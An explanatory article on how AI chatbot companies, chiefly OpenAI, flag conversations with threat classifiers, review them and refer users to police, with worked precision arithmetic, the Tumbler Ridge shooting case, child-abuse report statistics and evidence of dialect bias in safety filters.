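# Who bears the false positives when threat classifiers flag conversations for human review

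## What happens to a conversation after a classifier flags it?

Companies that run AI chatbots scan users' conversations with threat classifiers, which score each conversation for signs that someone may seriously harm others or themselves. If the score is high enough, an employee reads the conversation, and the company may then do nothing, close the account or tell the police. Some of these users are dangerous, but others are writing a thriller or raging about a former boss they will never go near.

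It is hard to tell which harmless people threat classifiers flag, and whether they flag some groups more often than others, because most published audits cover toxicity classifiers, which score text as rude, hateful or abusive. Toxicity and threats overlap only partly. A calm plan to poison a relative may not contain a rude word, and plenty of abusive messages threaten nobody. Error rates from toxicity classifiers are therefore only weak evidence of how threat classifiers might err until someone checks whether they hold on real chats.

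### From score to referral

The classifier scores each conversation and flags those that score above a threshold the company sets. Flagged conversations go to human review. Lowering the threshold flags more conversations from people who mean harm, but also more from people who don't. An escalation is any step after the flag that involves more people, from one staff reader up to the police. A referral is a report about a user that the company sends to the police or another authority.

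*Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, April 28, 2026) describes how these steps work for ChatGPT. OpenAI's detection tools include classifiers, blocklists, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer) and hash-matching, which compares files against a list of known forbidden ones. The tools cover users' behavior as well as their words. After a flag, trained staff review the exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the account over time. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems can pick up a worrying signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance."

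The staff reader can dismiss the flag or push it down the list as low risk. For what OpenAI calls a bannable offense, the company aims to revoke the user's access at once, and may also ban the person's other accounts and try to block new ones. The user can appeal. A smaller set of cases, those with indicators of serious real-world harm, goes on to a deeper investigation. Staff rate the risk against structured criteria, and mental-health and behavioral experts help with the difficult cases. When conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others," OpenAI notifies law enforcement.

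Most bans for violence are known only to the company and the user, but parents can learn of some cases. Parents who have linked accounts with a teenager may get a notice when the software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. Since July 2026, linked parents also get an alert when OpenAI deactivates a teen's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). For adults, OpenAI promised in April to notify a "trusted contact" when the user may need support.

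In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence or on badly hurting somebody else. Constantin wrote that the company may temporarily pause an account after several such endings. Losing a chat is a small penalty, but a novelist can lose one by mistake before any staff member has had the chance to review it.

All of this is OpenAI's own description of its practice. Review queues and referral criteria at Anthropic, Google and Meta may be quite different. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) mentions "a small team" of reviewers, but neither it nor the April post gives the number of staff, the time they spend on a case or the share of flags they dismiss.

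### Counting the errors

To illustrate the vocabulary, suppose a classifier scores 10,000 conversations, 20 of which come from people who are about to hurt someone. These figures are invented, and they make real threats far more common than is plausible, to keep the counting easy.

| | Real threat | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,895 | 9,900 |
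| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all conversations that are real threats, here 20 in 10,000, or 0.2 percent. Recall is the share of real threats that the classifier flags, here 15 of 20, or 75 percent. A false positive is a harmless conversation that the software or the company treats as a threat, and the table has 85 of them.

Those 85 false positives can be measured in two ways, with very different results. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that are flagged, which is 85 out of 9,980, or a little under 0.9 percent. Precision is the share of conversations flagged for review that are real threats, which is 15 out of 100, or 15 percent. A company spokesman could truthfully say that the classifier wrongly flags fewer than one harmless conversation in a hundred, while a critic could truthfully say that 85 of its 100 flags are wrong.

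The number of false positives also depends on the stage at which they are counted. If staff dismiss 80 of the 85 harmless conversations and ban the other five users, the system has produced 85 false positives at the flag and five at the ban. If staff also refer one of those five users to the police, there is one at the referral. An error figure is close to useless without its stage, because a police visit harms a user much more than having a stranger read their conversation.

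### Tumbler Ridge and the pressure to report more

OpenAI told its users about police referrals on August 26, 2025, in a few sentences of a long post about people in mental distress. It wrote that its reviewers could ban accounts and "may refer" a case to law enforcement if it involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The company was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Much of the reaction that Al-Sibai collected in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* was hostile, and the critics feared that the company would report too much.

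In June 2025, two months before that post, OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account. Its abuse detection had found the account under the heading "furtherance of violent activities," and the company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided against it, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the town's secondary school, and then killed herself.

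Accounts differ on what OpenAI's staff and management wanted to do. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police after Van Rootselaar described gun violence scenarios over several days, and that management decided against it. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI claim that two reviewers believed she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia, which has filed its own suit, alleges that leadership refused the review team's advice. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, notes that no court has tested these claims. OpenAI says the staff who looked at the account found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its bar for a referral.

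In either version, the classifier flagged the account, people read the conversations, and the company acted on them. The miss came at the last stage, when OpenAI applied its criteria for a referral, so a more sensitive classifier would not have prevented it. The remedies that followed affect both flagging and referral.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, set out those remedies in a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible to cover users who never discuss "the target, means, and timing" of planned violence but may still pose an imminent risk. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, the company would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. She wrote that this work with outside experts began "several months ago," so OpenAI seems to have started loosening the criteria before the shooting, which happened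 sixteen days before the letter. The shooting led OpenAI to disclose the change and to commit to setting up a direct point of contact with Canadian police, better detecting banned users who come back, and periodically reassessing the thresholds in the automated systems that look for violence.

O'Leary did not say whether the thresholds would rise or fall, though few people that month would have expected them to rise. If they fall, staff will see more harmless conversations. Looser referral criteria instead send more users to the police from the same set of flags, and some of those users will be harmless. The April post confirmed the looser criteria for ChatGPT as a whole, under which a user can be referred without specifying a target, means and timing.

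Since then, almost all the pressure on companies has been to report more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "grossly insufficient," DW reported. Canada's justice minister said the government might tighten the law if OpenAI did not change its safety protocols, according to The Logic, and Ottawa asked a panel whether chatbot companies should have to report imminent threats of violence. Some experts worried that setting the thresholds too low would harm privacy. When word spread that Solomon might press companies to report more of what they find in private chats, Geist (2026) argued in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* against using that lapsed bill to regulate chatbots.

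In June 2026 the government introduced a new bill, C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce a new statute on online services (the law firm Torys, *Bill C-34*, 2026). The bill would also put in place crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026).

The courts may matter more than the bill. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that by November 2026 OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting, all before a federal judge in California. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," British Columbia's lawyers wrote in the province's lawsuit. Another plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and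 argues that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots.

If the plaintiffs win, companies will owe damages for missed referrals to the police. Unless they also come to owe damages for needless ones, a company in doubt would best protect itself by calling the police.

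### The referral count

OpenAI reported on October 30, 2026 that it had made over 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter, a little more than two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, how the total compares with any earlier quarter, or how many users and conversations it was drawn from. Without the earlier figures, outsiders cannot tell whether referrals rose after the criteria loosened, and without the outcomes, nobody can estimate precision at the referral stage.

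OpenAI also wrote that the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots." It supported this with links to two news reports, one about a Brazilian farmer whose lawyer denies his guilt.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government requests for user data from January to June 2026: 620 for information other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. It also lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation. It gives no figure for the referrals that OpenAI makes on its own initiative when it fears violence.

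That may change with the first Community Safety Report, which OpenAI has promised for early 2027. It is to cover July to December 2026, with updates every six months, and to include anonymized examples and "relevant data." OpenAI has not listed the measures it will publish, and Rijo found no commitment to report bans, automatically ended chats or referrals by country. A single total every six months would let outsiders track growth, but they could not work out from it how many of the people counted were harmless.

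### Four things people call a false positive

Even with full data, false positives would be hard to count because people use the term for at least four situations that call for different remedies.

The clearest kind of false positive is misread text, where the user was writing fiction or asking about history and the software scored it as planning. Al-Sibai quoted a public defender who raised the example of criminal defense lawyers, who often write about crimes. In these cases the conversation usually contains evidence of innocence, so a patient reviewer who reads all of it can correct the error, unless they share the software's blind spots.

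Anger without intent is harder to judge. A man types that he is going to kill his brother-in-law, means it for about an hour, and does nothing. The classifier scores his words correctly, but rereading them won't show a reviewer what he will do tomorrow. The looser referral criteria probably affect people like him most. A named target, a weapon and a date are the obvious signs of a plan rather than an outburst. A company that no longer requires them will catch some planners who kept those details to themselves, but also some people who had no plan.

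Sometimes the text is a threat but the account holder did not write it. Families share logins, and thieves take over accounts. Al-Sibai asked what would stop a "swatter," someone who tricks armed police into raiding another person's home, from posing as the target and typing threats to ChatGPT. The classifier and the staff reader can then both be right about the conversation, while police go to the home of someone who did not write it. Reading the chat more carefully would do little to prevent this, but evidence about who was typing would help.

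Some users break a rule but endanger nobody. A student might press ChatGPT for bomb-making instructions to see whether it will refuse. OpenAI's policies prohibit weapons development and attempts to get around its safeguards, so a ban could be correct under the rules. It becomes a false positive only when somebody takes the ban as a finding that the student was dangerous. OpenAI's published wording makes this mistake easy, because it says reviewers determine whether flagged activity violates its policies "and/or" suggests that the user may carry out an act of violence. A single total of bans for violence would combine users who only broke a rule with users who seemed dangerous.

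In June 2025 OpenAI in effect classified Van Rootselaar as a user who had broken its rules but posed no imminent danger. The company learned that this was wrong because she attacked.

### Why the truth often stays unknown

For most users, no comparable event ever shows whether the threat was real. Suppose OpenAI refers a user to the police, officers visit him, and no violence follows in the next few months. The visit may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack to stop, and the record would look the same in both cases. An arrest is better evidence but not proof, since a person can face charges over words he would not have acted on. After a ban, the company may lose track of the user.

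A missed threat can come to light when the person carries out an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI discovered Van Rootselaar's second ChatGPT account only after her name became public. A needless referral comes to light only if the person referred complains publicly or sues. Companies, ministers and judges therefore learn mostly from missed threats, and would do so even if needless referrals were far more common.

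The outcome at Tumbler Ridge is known, but it is unclear whether a careful reader could have foreseen it in June 2025, because outsiders have not seen the conversations. OpenAI refused to give them to the provincial government, and its lawyers are trying to block the release of thousands of messages, McIntyre reported. O'Leary's assurance that the present criteria would catch the account also came without an estimate of how many other accounts that OpenAI banned for violence in 2025, but did not refer to the police, would be referred under those criteria.

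OpenAI could work that out from its own files. The answer would be unusually informative because no officer visited those users as a result of their chats, so if they hurt no one in the following year, a referral could not be the reason. The ban might still have had some effect. Finding out whether any of them went on to hurt someone would be harder, and would mean looking into the lives of people the company had already decided not to report.

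## How many of the people flagged are harmless?

The invented table in the previous section assumed that one conversation in 500 contained a real threat. That is far too high, and a more realistic base rate changes the result a great deal. Even a classifier that rarely flags a harmless conversation will make many errors when nearly every conversation it scores is harmless. Suicide prediction tools have the same problem.

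### Working out precision

Precision depends on the base rate, recall and the false-positive rate:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ [(base rate × recall) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

The base rate times recall gives the share of all conversations that are real threats and get flagged. The harmless share of conversations times the false positive rate gives the share that are harmless and get flagged. Together, these add up to the share of all conversations that the classifier flags.

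Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are real threats, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. A classifier with 90 percent recall and a 0.1 percent false-positive rate would flag 90 of the real threats and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless conversations. Its precision would be 90 out of 10,090, or 0.9 percent, so about 99 percent of the flagged conversations would be harmless. These figures are illustrative, since OpenAI has published none of its own.

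Accuracy, the share of conversations sorted correctly, is 99.9 percent for this classifier and 99.999 percent for one that never flags anything.

Human review then raises the precision. Suppose reviewers clear 95 percent of the harmless conversations and keep 90 percent of the real threats. That leaves 81 real threats and 500 harmless conversations, a precision of 14 percent, so about six out of seven of the remaining cases are still harmless. The company has also missed 19 real threats, ten at the classifier and nine at review.

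The table changes one assumption at a time. Every figure in it is invented.

| Assumption changed | Real threats flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision at the flag | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 14% |
| Recall of 100%, not 90% | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 15% |
| False-positive rate of 0.01%, not 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 62% |
| 1,000 real threats, not 100 | 900 | 10,000 | 8.3% | 62% |
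| 10 real threats, not 100 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 1.6% |
| Reviewers clear 99% of harmless cases, not 95% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 45% |

Raising recall from 90 to 100 percent would improve precision only slightly. The false-positive rate can fall tenfold or a hundredfold, and each drop would improve precision sharply. The base rate matters as much, but the company can't choose it and may not know it to within a factor of ten.

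Small improvements in how reliably reviewers clear harmless cases can greatly reduce the number that remain flagged. If reviewers clear 99 percent of 10,000 harmless cases instead of 95 percent, 100 remain instead of 500. Even 95 percent may be unrealistic, because the harmless conversations that reach reviewers are the ones that look most like threats.

The example counts conversations, but companies ban people, who may each have many conversations. If errors fell at random, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would give a person who has 1,000 harmless chats in a year a 63 percent chance of being flagged at least once. The errors almost certainly don't fall at random. A crime writer who works on the same murder every evening will trigger the classifier repeatedly, while someone who asks for recipes may never trigger it. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to any one person's risk,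 or to whether one group is at greater risk than another.

### Lowering the threshold after an attack

After a classifier misses an attack, the company using it will be tempted to lower the threshold for flagging conversations. Suppose this raises recall from 90 to 95 percent and the false-positive rate from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. Among 100 real threats and 10 million harmless conversations, the classifier would then miss five threats instead of ten, but flag 30,000 harmless conversations instead of 10,000.

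Under the old threshold, about one flagged conversation in 112 was a real threat. The lower threshold adds 20,005 flags, of which five are real threats, or about one in 4,000. We should expect this drop from any classifier that ranks conversations sensibly, because the clearest cases already score high and the conversations added by a lower threshold are less likely to be threats.

If reviewers work as well as before, they end up with 85 or 86 real threats instead of 81, and with 1,500 harmless cases instead of 500. The company would wrongly treat about 1,000 more people as threats to find four or five more dangerous ones.

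Reviewers may become less accurate, though. They have three times as many conversations to read, so unless the company hires more reviewers, each conversation gets a third of the time. If the rush leads them to keep 85 percent of the real threats instead of 90 percent, the company will have tripled its false positives and still caught about 81 threats, the same number as before the threshold moved.

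Another option is to loosen the criteria that reviewers apply, as OpenAI did for police referrals. Suppose the classifier stays at its original threshold, and reviewers now keep 95 percent of real threats but clear only 90 percent of harmless cases. They again keep 85 or 86 real threats, this time with 1,000 harmless cases. In this invented case, looser criteria catch as many real threats as changing the threshold does, with fewer harmless cases kept and no extra chats to read.

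Outsiders seldom see the scores that determine how steeply a real classifier's precision falls. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, point out that closed filtering services such as Microsoft's Azure interface do not return the probability scores researchers need to calculate average precision, which summarizes precision across all thresholds. Those services filter content for developers, and a threat classifier that runs inside a company is even harder for outsiders to test.

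### What police find in reports of abuse material

The best outcome figures for any comparable system come from the reporting of child sexual abuse material. Online services scan users' images, videos and messages and report suspected abuse material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which also receives OpenAI's reports. NCMEC forwards reports to police in the country concerned, and some forces count how many were useful.

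Unlike threat or toxicity classifiers, these systems do much of their scanning by comparing files with known illegal ones, and officers can settle many cases by looking at the picture. There is no list of known threats to compare a chat with, and a reader cannot tell from the text what its author will do later. The police figures also cover only cases that a company has decided to report, so they correspond to precision at the referral, not at the flag. For both reasons, they probably overstate the precision a threat classifier could achieve.

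Germany publishes the largest numbers. A 2025 joint press release by the interior ministry (BMI), the Federal Criminal Police (BKA) and the federal commissioner against child sexual abuse (UBSKM) reports that the BKA received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, and that 106,353 of them, or 52 percent, were criminally relevant under German law. The other 99,375, about 270 a day, pointed to no crime in Germany.

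The share of reports that are not criminally relevant has barely changed as the volume has grown. A BKA leaflet shows the total rising from 55,635 in 2020 to 180,287 in 2023 and then to the 2024 figure. A Bundestag (2025) paper lists 89,336 relevant reports for 2023, just under half. Meister (2026) reported in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, for the German news site netzpolitik.org, that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day in June 2026, about half of them not criminally relevant. The number had barely fallen after an EU exemption that let services scan private messages lapsed on April 3, because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap kept scanning. Rudl (2026) reported in *Freiwillige Chatkontrolle geht mit Verfahrenstrick durch* that Parliament let the exemption through again in July.

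Donata Vogtschmidt, a Left party member of the Bundestag, described the irrelevant half as false reports. That is reasonable from the reported person's point of view, but the software may not have erred in every case. American companies report to an American body, and some of what they report may break the companies' rules or US law without being a crime in Germany.

Not every relevant report starts a case either. BKA staff first check for criminal relevance, then look for leads and a responsible local force, and only then pass a case on. Holger Münch, the BKA's president, said that his officers had forwarded cases to state authorities 16,000 times from the 2024 reports (heise's *Sexual abuse*). That is about 8 per 100 reports, but the other 92 can't be assumed harmless, because several reports can concern one suspect and, by Münch's account, a quarter of leads do not identify anyone. A report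 can also be "criminally relevant" without leading to an investigation, a search, a charge or a conviction. *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum* (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026), a parliamentary question from the far-right AfD, asked the government to count those outcomes.

The Irish data are older and smaller but more detailed. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the national police what happened to the 4,192 reports they received from NCMEC in 2020, and published the answers in *An Garda Síochána unlawfully retains files on innocent people* (2022). Police had marked 852 as child abuse material and 471 as not. Examples they gave of content they would not pursue included children playing on a beach, nudists and adult pornography. Other reports were in categories such as "below the threshold," a label the police did not explain, or "age undetermined."

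Depending on which of these count as false, the same data give very different error rates:

| Counted as false reports | Reports | Share of 4,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Marked "not Child Abuse Material" | 471 | 11% |
| The above plus "below the threshold" | 1,077 | 26% |
| The above plus "age undetermined" | 1,583 | 38% |
| Everything not marked "Child Abuse Material" | 3,340 | 80% |

ICCL used the 11 percent figure and argued that the true figure is probably higher. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups that includes ICCL, said that only 20 percent of the reports were abuse material, which corresponds to the table's last row. That reading is too harsh because it counts against the software 940 reports in which police could not make progress with the IP address, which has no bearing on what the picture showed.

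It also seems to misread the categories. Without "adult" and "completed," the remaining eight add up to exactly 4,192, so they probably don't overlap, and the 852 would not include the 409 reports that police called "actionable." If the actionable reports also contained abuse material, as seems likely, the share rises from 20 to 30 percent before counting any of the unclear categories. A fair estimate is that between 11 and 38 percent of the reports were false, and the police labels don't allow a narrower range. It is also unclear whose errors these were. ICCL asked whether anyone had looked at the material before it reached Ireland, but had not received an answer when it published.

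There is less evidence for Switzerland. The federal police, fedpol, triage the NCMEC reports, as fedpol's *Paedophile crime* explains, but the most useful figures come from clickandstop.ch, a hotline where people can report web addresses. According to Kinderschutz Schweiz, the child protection foundation that publishes its statistics, the hotline received 4,472 reports in 2024 and 2,432 in 2025. The 2024 total was higher largely because of a temporary wave of automated reports, and fedpol found that the content in that wave was not criminally relevant. A single source that is faulty or reports too much can apparently overload a small system for months, which an annual average would not show.

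A correct match can still point to a harmless person. EDRi (2023) cites a Meta analysis of 150 accounts that the company had reported to NCMEC. Meta estimated that 75 percent of these users had not meant to harm a child and had shared the material for other reasons, such as outrage or a bad joke. They may well have broken the law, but a threat classifier is supposed to find people who will hurt someone, and by that standard most of the 150 would be false positives.

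The German figure gives some idea of how good a chat company's review would have to be. To reach 52 percent precision in the invented example, reviewers would have to keep the same 81 real threats and clear 99.25 percent of the 10,000 harmless conversations put before them, leaving only about 75 flagged.

### Is a low precision acceptable?

A defender of these systems can accept this arithmetic and still want the classifier, because preventing a death matters far more than the time spent reading harmless chats. At ten minutes each, reading the 10,090 flagged conversations in the example would take about 1,700 hours, roughly one employee's working year. Even the lower threshold would need only about three employees. If just one in ten of the 81 real threats would have ended in a killing, someone would have a chance to stop about eight attacks.

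Germany's detectives' union, BDK, says that a considerable share of investigations into child abuse images begin with reports generated by providers' detection technology. It knows that only about half of the 200,000 reports are relevant, but still wants voluntary scanning to continue. It opposes a legal duty to scan, which it considers too great an intrusion on private communication. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection says such tools have helped it get millions of images and videos removed from the internet. When academics warned that attackers could flood the police with false positives, the Centre replied that people could do the same to fire departments, presumably meaning that the risk is no reason to abandon the tools.

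The argument is strong for the 9,500 people whose chats a stranger reads and dismisses, though even dismissal may leave a record, as when the Irish police kept the email addresses, screen names and IP addresses of people they had cleared. It is weaker for the other 500. Whether six harmless people for each real threat is acceptable depends on whether the next step is a phone call, a lost account, a school suspension or a visit from armed police. The benefit is also less certain than the example implies, since a referral does not guarantee that the police will prevent the attack.

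The argument also holds only if reviewers check the flagged material. In June 2026 the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography because of two legal YouTube videos, one of them a 1988 documentary about the film composer Hans Zimmer. Meister (2026) wrote in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* that the police had evidently not checked the videos and admitted the mistake only after netzpolitik.org asked about it.

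## Are dialect speakers flagged more often?

Toxicity classifiers have often flagged harmless text more in some dialects than in standard English. No public audit appears to have tested whether threat classifiers do the same with chats, so the evidence has to come from related systems and from studies of how people read possible threats in strangers' posts. Most of it concerns African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak.

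### The 2019 findings

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained toxicity classifiers on two collections of tweets labeled by crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. The first collection had about 25,000 tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The second had about 100,000 labeled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

Twitter did not record anyone's dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated it with a statistical model that Blodgett and others built in 2016 from geolocated tweets and US census figures on race. The model uses the words in a tweet to estimate how closely it resembles the language of Black or white neighborhoods. The researchers called the language of white neighborhoods white-aligned English. Sap and colleagues then counted how often each classifier gave a bad label to tweets that the crowdworkers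 had not given that label.

| Collection | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, about 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second, about 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Both classifiers wrongly flagged harmless tweets as offensive more than five times as often when the tweets were in African American English. Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem, since the first classifier was right about 94.3 percent of the African American English tweets and only 87.5 percent of the white-aligned ones. It could be that accurate while wrongly flagging 46.3 percent of the harmless African American English tweets only if crowdworkers had called almost nine in ten of the African American English tweets offensive. A classifier that called nearly all of them offensive would therefore score well, even though it would wrongly flag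 most of the harmless ones. Because the 46.3 percent is based on that small harmless share, it is stronger evidence that the error rate is higher for African American English than of the exact rate.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a disparity in the same direction in five collections, including those two. They trained a simple classifier on each collection and ran it on tweets by people whose language the Blodgett model rated as strongly Black-aligned or white-aligned. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers flagged Black-aligned tweets more often. The classifier trained on the first collection labeled 17.3 percent of Black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5 percent of white-aligned tweets. Both exceptions involved a "racism" label that the classifiers rarely used.

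Davidson and colleagues measured how often classifiers flagged tweets, but they could not tell which flags were wrong because nobody had checked which tweets were abusive. Sap and colleagues could measure false positives, but only against crowdworkers' labels. If a worker wrongly marked a friendly tweet as offensive and the classifier agreed, the table counts the flag as correct, so the true gap may be wider than the one it shows.

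### How a misreading gets into the software

The problem can begin before anyone labels a tweet. Abuse is rare, so researchers often collect tweets by searching for words on a list of slurs and insults. Some of those words are common in African American English, which Davidson and colleagues think is why the first collection contains so much of it.

Crowdworkers then read each tweet without knowing who wrote it or to whom. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday," but a worker who doesn't know that may mark it as offensive. The workers may also be far from the speakers, as 48 percent of those who labeled the second collection were in Venezuela.

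The classifier is then trained on the label as if it were a fact about the tweet. Training adjusts the software until its answers match the labels, so any phrase that appears mostly in tweets marked offensive starts to raise the score. The training data contains too few harmless uses of the phrase to correct this. Once a company deploys the classifier, the phrase raises the score of every new text that contains it. Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw, scored the sentence about "his ass" at 95 percent and its plain equivalent at 6 percent.

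Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on the human judgments in this chain. Five workers judged each of 1,351 tweets, with different workers for each condition. Workers given only the text said 42.5 percent of the time that an African American English tweet could offend someone. The figure was 33.1 percent among workers told the likely dialect, and 30.1 percent among workers asked to consider the author's likely race.

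Some of this drop may come from workers not wanting to seem prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues note, but the same words still got different labels depending on what the reader knew about the writer. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews research that found annotators with more racist beliefs are more likely to rate the dialect as toxic. Even when feminist and anti-racism activists did the labeling, as they did for one of the five collections that Davidson and colleagues used, the resulting classifier called Black-aligned tweets sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

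A threat classifier could acquire the same fault if the people who label its training chats don't know the dialect. It could also acquire it if engineers train it on conversations that earlier reviewers escalated, some of which they had misread.

### Dialect, race or swearing?

Davidson and colleagues concede that estimated dialect is not race, since many Black Americans don't write in African American English and some people who do are not Black. They also concede that the estimate could be circular, because the words that mark a tweet as Black-aligned may be the same ones that mark it as abusive.

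Sap and colleagues also ran their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 people who had reported their own race in a survey. Tweets by Black participants were 1.5 times as likely as those by white participants to be labeled offensive. The ratio was more than two for tweets estimated to be in African American English. Only 374 of the participants were Black, and the comparison measures how often tweets were labeled offensive, not how often the label was wrong. The 1.5 ratio is the better measure of disparate impact by race, while the larger one is more useful for predicting what happens to somebody who writes in the dialect.

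A more serious objection is that swearing, rather than dialect, might explain the gaps. Davidson and colleagues found one spelling of a racial slur, which many Black Americans use among themselves without hostility, fifteen times as often in Black-aligned tweets as in white-aligned ones. When they compared only tweets containing that word, most gaps shrank and a few reversed. The classifier trained on the first collection labeled 57.8 percent of these Black-aligned tweets as hate speech, compared with 64.5 percent of the white-aligned ones. Among tweets containing a common sexist insult, however, the gap widened for the classifier trained on the second collection, which labeled Black-aligned tweets as hate speech 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones.

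Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice*, tried to separate the effects of vocabulary and grammar. They trained newer classifiers on the same two collections, then replaced each swear word in about 6,000 African American English tweets with a milder one. The share labeled offensive fell from 96 to 64 percent under one classifier, and the share labeled hate speech fell from 28 to 5.5 percent under the other. Grammar seemed to matter little, since tweets with any of four grammatical features typical of the dialect, such as "be" for habitual action or several negatives in one sentence, were no more likely to get a bad label than the rest of the sample.

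The grammar result is weaker than it looks, because the whole sample was in African American English. If the classifiers penalized the whole dialect, tweets with a given grammatical feature would still score about the same as tweets without it. Harris and colleagues had no white-aligned tweets for comparison, so they could not say how much of the gap between groups comes from swearing. Swearing is also hard to separate from dialect, since "ass" works as ordinary emphasis in many African American English sentences.

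If swear words cause most of the gap, software that looks for plans to hurt someone might treat dialect speakers more fairly than a toxicity classifier does. One of the reworded tweets gives reason to doubt this. A fan had asked why the wrestler Kane didn't "beat the hell out of" his rival CM Punk, and one classifier called this offensive while the other called it hate speech. With "hell" censored, both called it normal, although the fan still wanted Kane to beat Punk up. A threat classifier would have to assess the reference to violence, which these classifiers ignored, and the toxicity research doesn't show how well it would do that in dialect.

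A higher threshold may not solve the problem either. In *How AI Fails* (2025), a toxicity model wrongly flagged harmless African American English more often than harmless Standard American English at every threshold except the extremes. Most of the African American English posts still scored low, with a median of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a larger share of them scored high. Those high scores matter most to a company that flags only a tiny share of its chats, because it flags the chats that score highest.

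### What a 2026 audit of image filters found

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, August 2026) is the largest recent test of safety filters by dialect, and it covers text-to-image generators. The researchers began with 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful requests in Standard American English and had a language model, GPT-5.4, rewrite each one in five dialects to create matched pairs. They ran all the requests through three text filters: NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a request with a set of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's Moderation API, which scores text for several kinds of harm.

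The table gives the share of harmless requests that each filter wrongly flagged.

| English variety | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI Moderation API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 3.8% | 0.21% |
| African American | 32.4% | 8.1% | 0.09% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 2.8% | 0.21% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 8.6% | 0.25% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 1.3% | 0.17% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 6.5% | 0.17% |

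NSFW-T flagged harmless requests in African American English twice as often as in Standard American English, and those in Chicano English nearly three times as often. It scored a description of an unmade bed and an open laptop at 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English. But it treated Indian English almost exactly like standard English and flagged Jamaican English less often.

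Any unusual spelling might confuse a filter, so Kim and colleagues ran a control. They added random typos to the standard requests until these differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, on a numerical measure of similarity. The typos changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point, so its gaps for African American and Chicano English come from something in the dialect text itself. Typos alone raised LatentGuard's false-positive rate by about 3 points, compared with 4.3 points for African American English, so its extra false positives look more like general trouble with unfamiliar text.

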